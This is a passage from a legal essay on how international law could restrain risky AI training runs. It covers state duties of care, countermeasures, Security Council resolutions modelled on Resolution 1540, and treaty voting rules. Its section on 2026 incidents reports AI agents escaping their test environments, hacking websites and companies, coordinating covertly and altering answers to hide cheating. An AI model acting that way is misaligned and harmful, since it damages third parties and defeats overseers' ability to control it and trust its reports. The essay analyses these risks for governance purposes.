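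The climate judges had much more evidence to rely on, including decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and they called the risk "indisputably established". For AI, the UN has a new scientific panel of 40 experts. Courts could come to rely on its assessments in a similar way, but only if its members largely agree.

### Lives abroad and unknown odds

The right to life raises a separate difficulty, because human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction. Courts disagree about how far that jurisdiction extends. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other European states, because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a broader view in 2017, holding that people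 abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction if activities under the state's effective control harm them.

For extinction, this disagreement may not matter much. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the host's own population, which the host undoubtedly has to protect. That duty would be enough to require regulation, and foreigners would benefit too. The disagreement matters more for lesser disasters. If a system was likely to disrupt only foreign power grids, the host could argue that its human rights treaties protect none of the people in danger.

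How much care a state owes is even harder to determine. If estimates of the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people range from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, the expected number of deaths lies between 800,000 and 800 million. Even the lower figure is so large that a government could not use the uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A measure that reduced the risk by a tenth would save between 80,000 and 80 million lives in expectation, which would justify independent testing or mandatory incident reports.

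An expensive measure, such as stopping all large training runs for twenty years, is different because a government would have to weigh delayed medicines and lost growth against the risk. The answer might depend on which end of the range is right. The usual formulation of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "cost-effective measures". Precaution therefore makes a fairly strong case for inexpensive safeguards, but it does not by itself settle whether there should be a compute limit or where it should be set.

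### The break-ins of 2026

The no-harm rule can now be tested on real cases from 2026. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other AI agents. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data site. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to the UN panel's account, summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the agents had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

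Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It acknowledged that an early version of its Claude model had hacked three companies during training, and in September it reported a fourth incident.

If Germany or Australia claimed that the United States, as OpenAI's home state, had breached its duty of care, the claim would have to overcome several obstacles.

First, the harm must be significant and cross a border. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the best-known of these break-ins was largely confined to the United States, except for its effects on foreign users. The German case crossed a border, but the takeover of one website may be too minor. Australia has a stronger case because the target belonged to its government, although an agent that reads health statistics does less damage than one that changes patients' records.

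Australia could also complain that the break-in violated its sovereignty. In *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem writes that a state can breach its obligation to respect another's sovereignty in two ways: by infringing the other state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its inherently governmental functions. Running a health data service might qualify as a governmental function, but reading the data without disrupting the service may not amount to interference. Governments still disagree about whether respect for sovereignty is a separate customary obligation, a debate that van Benthem leaves aside.

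### Whose conduct, and does intent matter?

A claim about sovereignty would also be difficult because OpenAI is a private company. Under the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, the standard account of what follows when a state breaks international law, a company's acts normally count as the state's only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's instructions, direction or control. None of the accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that the US government directed the agents. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* likewise concludes that the actions of AI agents in general are not directly attributable to a state.

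The no-harm rule avoids this obstacle because it concerns what the government itself failed to do. In their analysis of the climate opinion, Tigre, Martini and colleagues note that the Court made states accountable for private businesses. A state may therefore be responsible for regulating them carelessly. Australia would argue that the United States let a company test dangerous agents without adequate safeguards, and would not need to claim that the United States itself hacked Australia's website.

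That claim depends on what the American government knew or should have found out. The break-ins in Germany and Australia happened before the one at Hugging Face but became public only in September. In June, the government might honestly have said that nothing like this had happened before, but it could not say so about a similar break-in in 2027.

A government also can't plead ignorance if it made no serious attempt to learn what its companies were doing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows how easily such information can go unreported. OpenAI did not report another incident, involving the software library RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks unclear reporting rules may be part of the reason. Requiring prompt reports would help a state show due diligence.

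Nobody appears to have wanted these break-ins, which raises the issue of intent. Van Benthem asks what would follow if a state used an AI model to defend itself and the model, without its operators' knowledge, launched an operation that interfered with another state's sovereignty. Attribution would be much easier than with OpenAI because the state would be the user.

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the rule. The ban on intervention requires coercion, and it's hard to see how a government could coerce another by accident. A state can breach a duty of due diligence simply by failing to take reasonable care. It is less settled whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent. Requiring it would let a state escape responsibility by using systems it did not understand, but without that requirement a state might have to answer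 for an accident that no amount of care could have prevented.

On these facts, negligence looks like Australia's best argument, although I would not call it a strong case.

 It would grow stronger with every later incident, because each one makes the next easier to foresee.

Public warnings from the industry also make it harder for a government to say later that it had no reason to look into the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* is more hesitant about a new treaty, because governments might weaken existing standards to reach consensus. That risk is real, but the existing standards leave much unsettled.

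One gap is compensation for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The Court did not treat strict liability, which requires payment even without fault, as a general rule between states, but it left open whether states are developing it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes liability rules tied to national territory as increasingly inadequate for AI and draws on models from other fields, including strict liability and pooled compensation funds. States would probably have to consent to such a fund.

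### Courts that need permission

Even a state with a good claim may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in general, in a treaty or for that case. Fewer than half of UN members have accepted it in general, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has done so.

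A duty owed to all states gives more states a right to complain, but it does not give the International Court of Justice power to hear their complaints. The Gambia could sue Myanmar over genocide in 2019 because both had joined a convention that sends such disputes to the Court. Jackson and Paddeu count only one case so far, Nicaragua's against Germany, that rests even partly on customary duties owed to all states.

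An advisory opinion does not require the host state's consent, since a majority in the General Assembly can request one. However, it would not bind the host. The climate opinion also took almost 28 months from request to answer, and a training run could be over long before then. An opinion would be more useful if obtained before anyone had to apply the no-harm rule to a particular state, because it could settle whether the rule covers AI.

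### Countermeasures

States can also enforce the law themselves through countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but are lawful as a response to another state's breach. Suspending a trade agreement is a typical example. Refusing to give voluntary aid is not a countermeasure, because a state can legally withhold aid it doesn't owe.

The Articles on State Responsibility set strict limits on countermeasures. Under Article 49, a countermeasure must aim to make the offender comply, not to punish it, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible. Article 50 rules out force and violations of fundamental human rights. Article 51 requires the countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury. Under Article 52, the injured state must normally first call on the offender to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to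 protect its rights. Article 53 requires the injured state to stop once the offender has complied.

The Articles distinguish an injured state (Article 42) from other states to which the offender owed the same duty (Article 48).

| What a state may do | Injured state | Other state owed the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that the breach stop | Yes | Yes |
| Claim reparation | Yes, for itself | Only for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
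| Sue | If the court has jurisdiction | If the court has jurisdiction |
| Take countermeasures | Yes, within the limits above | Unsettled |

The last entry is unsettled because the Commission's members could not agree on it. Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission found too little state practice to recognise a right of those states to take countermeasures. Governments have since disagreed, including over cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia's president said states could take countermeasures in support of an injured state, while France's defence ministry said they could not.

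Supporters of a wider right to take countermeasures point out that a small victim can do little alone against a large offender. Opponents worry that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers and decide who had broken the law. A state that takes countermeasures risks acting illegally if it has misjudged the facts, but a large state can bear that risk far more easily than a small one.

States could avoid this dispute by relying on another part of Article 42, which also treats a state as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the states to which the duty is owed. The standard example is a disarmament treaty, in which each party holds back only because the others do. A compute agreement would work in much the same way among its members. The host is not a member, so the members would have to show that its customary duty works this way too, which would extend the law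 considerably.

### The duty of care in the test case

Timing is a serious obstacle in the test case because the host has not yet harmed anyone. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The Court applied this rule to genocide in 2007. It held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same reasoning applies to AI, other states might have no claim over the training run itself until after the disaster, when a claim could be worthless.

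Duties to assess a risk and to consult differ because a state can break them before anything goes wrong. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along a border river without first assessing its environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The host's neighbours should therefore begin by asking for its risk assessment and for talks. If the host refused, they would immediately have a plausible complaint, provided these duties extend beyond the environment. But a missing assessment justifies only a proportionate response, which might include suspending a technology agreement but probably not a crippling trade ban.

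If the host in version A carried out a serious assessment, consulted its neighbours and supervised the developer closely, it might meet its duty of care even if the run exceeded the compute limit. The no-harm rule governs how carefully the host must act, and prohibits the run only if no reasonable precautions would be enough. Limited resources might excuse some shortcomings, but a state that can host one of the world's largest training runs could hardly claim it lacked the means to examine the risks.

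The permanent member in version B would have to meet a higher standard than a weaker state, since it has more experts and money. But the rule would also be harder to enforce against it, because it could decline to appear in court and answer countermeasures with damaging ones of its own.

In both versions, the duty of care weakens the host's claim that the rule of non-intervention makes the training run its own affair, but it does not permit anyone to enter the host's territory or destroy its data centre. A state that wanted to do either without the host's consent would need another legal basis, such as the disputed plea of necessity or an order from the Security Council, which held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026.

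## How the UN Security Council can bind every state

A Security Council order would bind the host even if the host objected. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. These fifteen governments can create duties for all 193 UN members, including duties that no treaty contains.

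### From a finding to an order

The Council must first determine, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A breach or an act of aggression means that someone has already used force, but a threat can exist before anyone does. The Charter does not define a threat. In the Tadić case in 1995, the appeals judges of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that finding one is largely a political judgement, although the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

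Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures before it decides anything else. It could tell the host to pause the training run for sixty days while experts examined it, without ruling on whether the run was lawful.

Article 41 covers measures short of force. It lists interrupting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations, but only as examples. Duško Tadić, the defendant in the 1995 case, argued that the Council could not create a criminal court because Article 41 does not mention one, and the judges disagreed. Likewise, the Council would not be barred from restricting computer chips just because the Charter does not mention them.

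If the Council considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to force under Article 42 without trying them first. The Charter provides for members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no member has ever signed the necessary agreement. In practice, the Council authorises willing states to use force, as it did in Libya in 2011.

The duty to obey under Article 25 covers the Council's decisions but not its recommendations, so whether a resolution is binding depends largely on its wording. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that the answer must be judged from the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes. The phrase "decides that all States shall" creates an obligation, while "calls upon" usually does not.

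Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. This rule worked against Libya in 1992, when the United States and Britain wanted it to surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya relied on an aviation convention that allowed it to try the suspects itself. The Council then ordered Libya to comply, and the Court declined to protect Libya's treaty rights while the case was pending, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail. In the test case, an investment treaty protecting a foreign company's data centre would not release the host from its duty to shut the centre down.

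A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. An abstention by a permanent member is not a veto, but seven abstentions would defeat any resolution because they leave only eight votes. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. A single permanent member can therefore block a binding order on AI, but it would need other members' help to block a meeting on the subject.

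### What states agreed to when they joined

States that join the UN give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace under Article 24 and agree that it acts on their behalf. Lawyers call this delegated authority, which means that states have given general consent in advance for an international body to make decisions that bind them.

That consent is fairly weak. The UN had 51 original members, and most of today's members, many of them former colonies, accepted a Charter that others had written. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and staying out of the UN is hardly practical for a modern state. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving but returned the following year. The permanent members consented on much better terms, since each can veto any order the Council might give it.

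Because members need only obey decisions that accord with the Charter, a state hosting a training run could argue that the run is no threat to the peace and that the Council had exceeded its powers. But the state would have trouble finding a court to hear the argument, because the International Court of Justice has no general power to review the Council's decisions. The Court can consider their validity only if the issue arises in a case or a request for an advisory opinion that is properly before it.

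### Terrorism and weapons: rules for every state

For its first half-century, the Council mostly gave orders about particular conflicts. But on 28 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice. The resolution named no country and had no end date.

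Several of the financial duties came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified by then and which was not yet in force. In a meeting that lasted a few minutes, the Council made these rules binding on every state, though almost none had accepted them by treaty.

The Security Council adopted its second set of general rules, Resolution 1540, on 28 April 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad. The existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly restrain states, which left gaps that private traffickers could exploit. The resolution requires every state to refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek such weapons, pass and enforce laws against their activities, and establish controls over the weapons and related materials. These controls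 include accounting for materials, guarding them, and checking borders and exports.

The negotiations took about eight months, and several governments objected to the method. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative and could not "legislate for the world". He added that the Council could not enforce the disarmament duties of its five permanent members, which had nuclear weapons and the veto. India worried that the Council would upset the balance between itself and the General Assembly, and Brazil complained about the neglect of disarmament.

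Pakistan and Brazil nevertheless voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. Before the vote, the sponsors had dropped a reference to an American-led scheme for intercepting weapons shipments, at China's request, and agreed that the committee overseeing the resolution would have no power to impose sanctions. The sponsors worked hard to get every state's consent even though the law did not require it.

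Stefan Talmon, a scholar of international law, defended the new practice within limits in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). He defined legislation as imposing general and abstract duties, which apply to all states in an indefinite number of cases. He saw nothing in the Charter that confines the Council to threats from a particular state or event, so he thought it could address a type of danger, such as nuclear terrorism, before any terrorist had built a bomb. But he held that the Council may legislate only to preserve peace, that its rules must be proportionate, and that it needs broad support among states because their parliaments and police have to carry out the rules.

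Critics reply that states agreed to a body for handling crises, and that this does not obviously give it the power to legislate. The objection has force, but practice has weakened it. In 2014 the Council unanimously ordered all states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorist purposes, and few governments now deny that Resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind them.

States have complied with Resolution 1373 much better formally than in practice. Within about two years, every UN member had sent at least one report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which the Council had set up to monitor the resolution. But reports take little effort, and a law against terrorist financing may go unenforced. The resolution also does not define terrorism, which made it easier for repressive governments to claim they were obeying the UN when they prosecuted their opponents. In 2010 Martin Scheinin, then the UN's special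 rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, recommended replacing it with a resolution that did not rest on Chapter VII.

The machinery has nevertheless lasted. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council met in September 2026, 25 years after the attacks, to review it, with militants' use of AI and drones among the main concerns.

States were slower to report on Resolution 1540. Their reports were due within six months, by October 2004, but in April 2006 only 129 of 191 members had submitted one. By 2016, 176 of 193 had reported, but the committee's reviews still found many countries without laws on some of what the resolution covers. Some governments were held back more by a lack of lawyers, customs officers or money than by unwillingness, and the committee mainly tries to match them with donors who can help. An AI resolution would meet the same problem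 in most countries, but few of them host large training runs.

### Disease and climate

The Council has also treated a disease as a threat to the peace. In Resolution 2177, adopted unanimously on 18 September 2014, it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak threatened international peace and security. Ebola had by then killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution.

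The resolution helps the case for a similar finding about AI, because it treated a virus outbreak as a threat even though there was no attack or hostile intent. But it did not invoke Chapter VII, and it mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions. The worst-affected governments had also asked for international action. The resolution is therefore a precedent for reading "threat" broadly, but a weak one for giving orders to a state that refuses to cooperate.

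Agreement was harder during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Council did not call for a worldwide ceasefire until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the pandemic. The delay was largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the WHO.

In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change proposed by Ireland and Niger. The draft would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflicts and asked the Secretary-General to report on them. It set no emission limits. It had 113 co-sponsors, and twelve Council members voted for it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador objected to turning a scientific and economic question into a political one, while India wanted the subject left to the UN's climate treaty, where every country has a seat.

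AI falls between these cases. Like terrorism and weapons trafficking, it could help a small group do great damage, and in 2004 the Council was willing to act before such damage occurred. But Ebola was already killing people when the Council acted, whereas the AI break-ins of 2026 did limited harm. As with climate change, the largest sources of the risk are major powers with a lot to lose from restrictions.

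### What courts can check

Courts have found an indirect way to supervise the Council. In October 2001 a UN sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence or gave him a hearing.

In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The judges reviewed the European regulation that carried out the UN's decision, not the decision itself, and held that even a Security Council order could not excuse the EU from respecting fundamental rights. The EU then listed Kadi again with a short summary of reasons. In 2013 the court ruled that the authorities had to substantiate at least one of those reasons and had not done so. The UN had removed him from its own list in 2012.

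The case left governments bound by the Council's order but prevented by European law from carrying it out. This conflict helped prompt the Council to create an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list, and to make the ombudsperson's recommendations hard to overrule two years later.

An AI resolution that froze the assets of named companies or engineers would probably face similar challenges. The 2013 judgment allows sensitive material, such as details of dangerous capabilities, to be withheld from the person concerned, but the judges must be able to weigh it. This court review partly meets the test of reviewability, at least for people and companies in Europe. The host state could hardly use a European court to overturn an order addressed to it.

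### The Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, during Britain's presidency, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* reports that at that meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to hold back others' technology.

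The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, told the meeting that a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, as Zhang (2024) reports in *China's envoy*.

By the third meeting, which South Korea held on 24 September 2025, the United States had changed its position. Its delegate told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, identifies him as Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United States also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress.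 China called for a consensus on global governance.

Members also disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Some thought it had to keep up with new technology to prevent threats. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Security Council Report notes that Russia in particular did not want the Council to pre-empt negotiations under way elsewhere. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to follow how AI affects the Council's work. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that the four states took no position in the statement on how to govern AI.

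The meeting of 23 September 2026, chaired by France, dealt more directly with the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that humans lose control. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told ambassadors about that summer's break-ins and said that the AI agents had also changed their answers to hide their cheating. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in its systems over five days.

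Three company heads also spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for quick incident reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents had done. These proposals would need cooperation between states but not necessarily an order from the Council.

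France made the fullest case for Council involvement. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this would bring AI within the Council's remit. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's Ed Miliband agreed that companies could not prevent a disaster alone.

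The United States refused, although two of the company heads asking for safeguards were American. Kratsios said fears about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In June, however, a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, had called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

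China supports global governance in principle but opposes much of what would make it coercive. Fu Cong spoke in September against technological blocs and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. At another Council debate on 24 November, he defended every country's right to peaceful technology and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that China also opposes using a technological lead to interfere in other states' affairs. A small state hosting a training run would quote those words in its defence, though China might interpret them differently if the run were on its own border.

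Russia's deputy ambassador agreed in September that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide how and that international talks should be inclusive and proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia's UN mission also sees a high risk that Western members, which it says predominate on the Council, would impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, according to the legal news agency RAPSI (*Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, 2026). The complaint is odd because Russia has a veto, but it is close to what Pakistan said in 2004.

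UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than any of these three powers at the November debate. He called for a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, and said that the Council has a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising the world (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Council's attention but has no vote.

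None of these meetings led to a finding under Article 39. In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concluded that AI's implications for such findings remain "underdeveloped". The Council also has no regular access to technical experts on AI, and the permanent members are too divided to create a special committee or agenda item. The paper recommends adapting existing tools, for example by holding recurring briefings and clarifying when AI could amount to a threat to the peace.

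The debates themselves are more promising, according to the paper, because governments gradually build customary law when they keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control". This may happen for human control over weapons, which has wide support. It is much less likely for limits on AI training, because every debate since 2025 has also given the United States a chance to record its opposition.

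### An AI resolution on the model of 1540

If the permanent members changed their minds, Resolution 1540 would be the natural template, since it deals with private actors and leaves the details to national law. An AI version might look roughly like the text below. The weights it mentions are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI |
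|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors that seek weapons of mass destruction | Give no money, chips or data-centre space to unlicensed developers training above the compute limit |
| Pass and enforce laws against private weapons programmes | Make unlicensed training above the limit a crime |
| Account for and guard materials, and control exports | Register large data centres, protect model weights and control exports of advanced chips |
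| Report to a committee on the steps taken | Report national laws, large training runs and serious incidents to a committee |

Incident reporting would be the easiest part to agree on. Bengio and the company heads all asked for some form of it, and the United States and China have already made a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. Licences would be much harder, given the American position.

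Copying Resolution 1540 would leave a gap in the test case. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting "under the lawful authority of any State". That definition would cover a rogue company, but the host state could exempt its developer by granting it a licence. To prevent this, the Council would have to set minimum conditions for licences or prohibit training runs above the limit, whoever conducts them. Either measure would restrict governments themselves, which Resolution 1540 mostly avoids, and each permanent member would have to consider its own training runs before voting.

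The Council may also act too slowly, so general rules have to exist before the crisis. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and the host has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second in practice. Together they would reach the limit in about 116 days. A resolution adopted in seventeen days, like the one in 2001, would come when the run had used about 15 percent of the permitted computation, but one that took eight months to negotiate, like the one in 2004, would come after the run had passed the limit.

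The Council should also decide in advance when the rules end. The 1540 Committee's mandate expires unless the Council renews it, but the duties Resolution 1540 places on states have no end date. Repealing them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A compute limit designed this way might stay in force long after it had become pointless or harmful. Having the limit expire after, say, three years would avoid this, but it would also let one permanent member end the limit by refusing to renew it.

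China's attitude to Resolution 1540 suggests what it might want in return. At a March 2026 briefing on the resolution's committee, Fu Cong emphasised universal security and the legitimate concerns of all nations, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). For AI, those concerns would probably include access to chips and models for countries that accept the controls.

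### The small state and the permanent member

In version A, the Council could bind the host without waiting for a general resolution. It would find that this particular training run threatens the peace, order the host to stop it, and impose sanctions if the host did not comply. The order would bind the host even though it had refused to join the compute agreement. The Charter's protection of domestic affairs would not block the order, because that protection does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII.

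The Council has already ordered a state to stop a technical activity with peaceful uses, when it demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. The evidence about AI would be easier to dispute. The Council would need to explain why one training run was dangerous when larger ones elsewhere were not, and it has no expert body of its own to consult. The UN's scientific panel could help, although its task is to assess AI in general, not to inspect individual data centres.

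A permanent member allied with the host might veto the order. But the current opposition to global governance does not guarantee that the small state would be safe from such an order. The United States objects to limits on its own companies, but it might favour an order that stopped a newcomer and left those companies alone. China and Russia might also prefer fewer competitors. The permanent members agreed on a similar arrangement in 2004, with strict rules against private weapons programmes, while keeping their own arsenals. Such an order would be lawful but would clearly fail the test of equal application.

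In version B the host would veto the resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or encourages settlement through regional bodies. Under Chapter VI the Council can investigate and recommend, so other states could argue that the host must abstain from a vote on a recommendation, but they could not argue this about a vote on an order. Members have rarely enforced the abstention rule.

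### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

The General Assembly prepared for such vetoes in 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking the Council over the war in Korea. Under its *Uniting for Peace* resolution, the Assembly takes up a matter if the Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice, and no state can veto the request.

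Since 2022 the Assembly has also planned to meet within ten working days of any veto, so that the state that cast it has to face a debate. In version B, the host would at least have to hear from the countries it put at risk.

The Assembly can condemn the host, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion and recommend measures to its members. In May 1951 it recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, whose forces were fighting UN troops. A recommendation to stop selling advanced chips to the host would be much like that embargo.

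The General Assembly cannot order any of this. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that only the Council can require coercive action, although the Assembly can make recommendations and organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned. *Uniting for Peace* lets the Assembly recommend force, but only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run that had not yet harmed anyone would at most be a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could not recommend bombing the data centre under the resolution.

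Another obstacle is that Assembly recommendations about international peace and security need the support of two-thirds of the members that vote yes or no. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 141 states voted to deplore the aggression and 5 voted against. AI divides governments much more. In November 2026 an Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft left out military uses of AI, yet it won only 58 percent of the votes for or against, which would be too few for a recommendation about peace and security.

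A recommendation also gives weaker legal protection to the states that follow it. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties, but a recommendation creates no obligation. If the Council ordered a country to stop exporting chips to the host, the country could comply even if it had promised by treaty to trade freely with the host. If the Assembly had only recommended this, the country would need to find an exception in the trade treaty itself.

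## Treaty bodies that can outvote their members

The General Assembly can only recommend measures, but some specialised treaties let most of their members change the rules for the rest. A state consents once, by ratifying the treaty, and the treaty sets out how later decisions will bind it. Like the Security Council, these treaty bodies exercise delegated authority, but they cover much narrower subjects and no member has a permanent veto. Members usually make these decisions at regular meetings, which *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* describes as essentially "international legislatures".

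States usually change a treaty by amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This respects consent but can leave parties with different obligations. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had 188 parties in November 2004, but its four amendments were in force for 175, 164, 121 and 84 of them (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution*). If an agreement on AI compute developed in the same way, rival states that host the compute could end up with different limits on training.

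### Ozone: binding the outvoted

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also provides a faster procedure, called adjustment, for tightening the schedule on a chemical the treaty already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. As a last resort, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice of the decision.

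The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, for example, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996), without any party having to ratify it.

The rule requiring two separate majorities replaced one that favoured the biggest users. Under the old rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the text of the change published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The new rule prevents either rich or poor countries from imposing an adjustment on the other group.

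The parties have rarely used the voting rule. They have made seven rounds of adjustments, the latest in 2018, but according to Sentient Media they did not vote on anything until 2016, so the first six rounds passed by consensus. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told the outlet that consensus works only "because there is a threat of a vote". A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

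But the parties may also have held no votes because they had little to disagree about. Gehring points out that when they accepted the procedure, the chemicals were well known and everyone expected them to be phased out. No one knows whether a large producer would have obeyed a decision it had voted against. Governments have been reluctant to adopt the procedure in other treaties. Gehring knew of no other treaty with it in 2007, and Scott (2018), in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, still called it unique among environmental agreements.

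### Shipping: silence counts as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping, developed a milder procedure. Amendments to its early treaties had usually needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and governments were slow to accept them. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to its main safety treaty of 1960 received enough acceptances to enter into force.

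IMO's answer was tacit acceptance, under which a new rule binds every member that does not object within a set time. Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, shows how it works for the treaty's technical annexes:

1. Two-thirds of the parties voting adopt the amendment.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object. If a third of them do so, or if objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, the amendment fails for everyone.
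3. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for all parties except those that have opted out.

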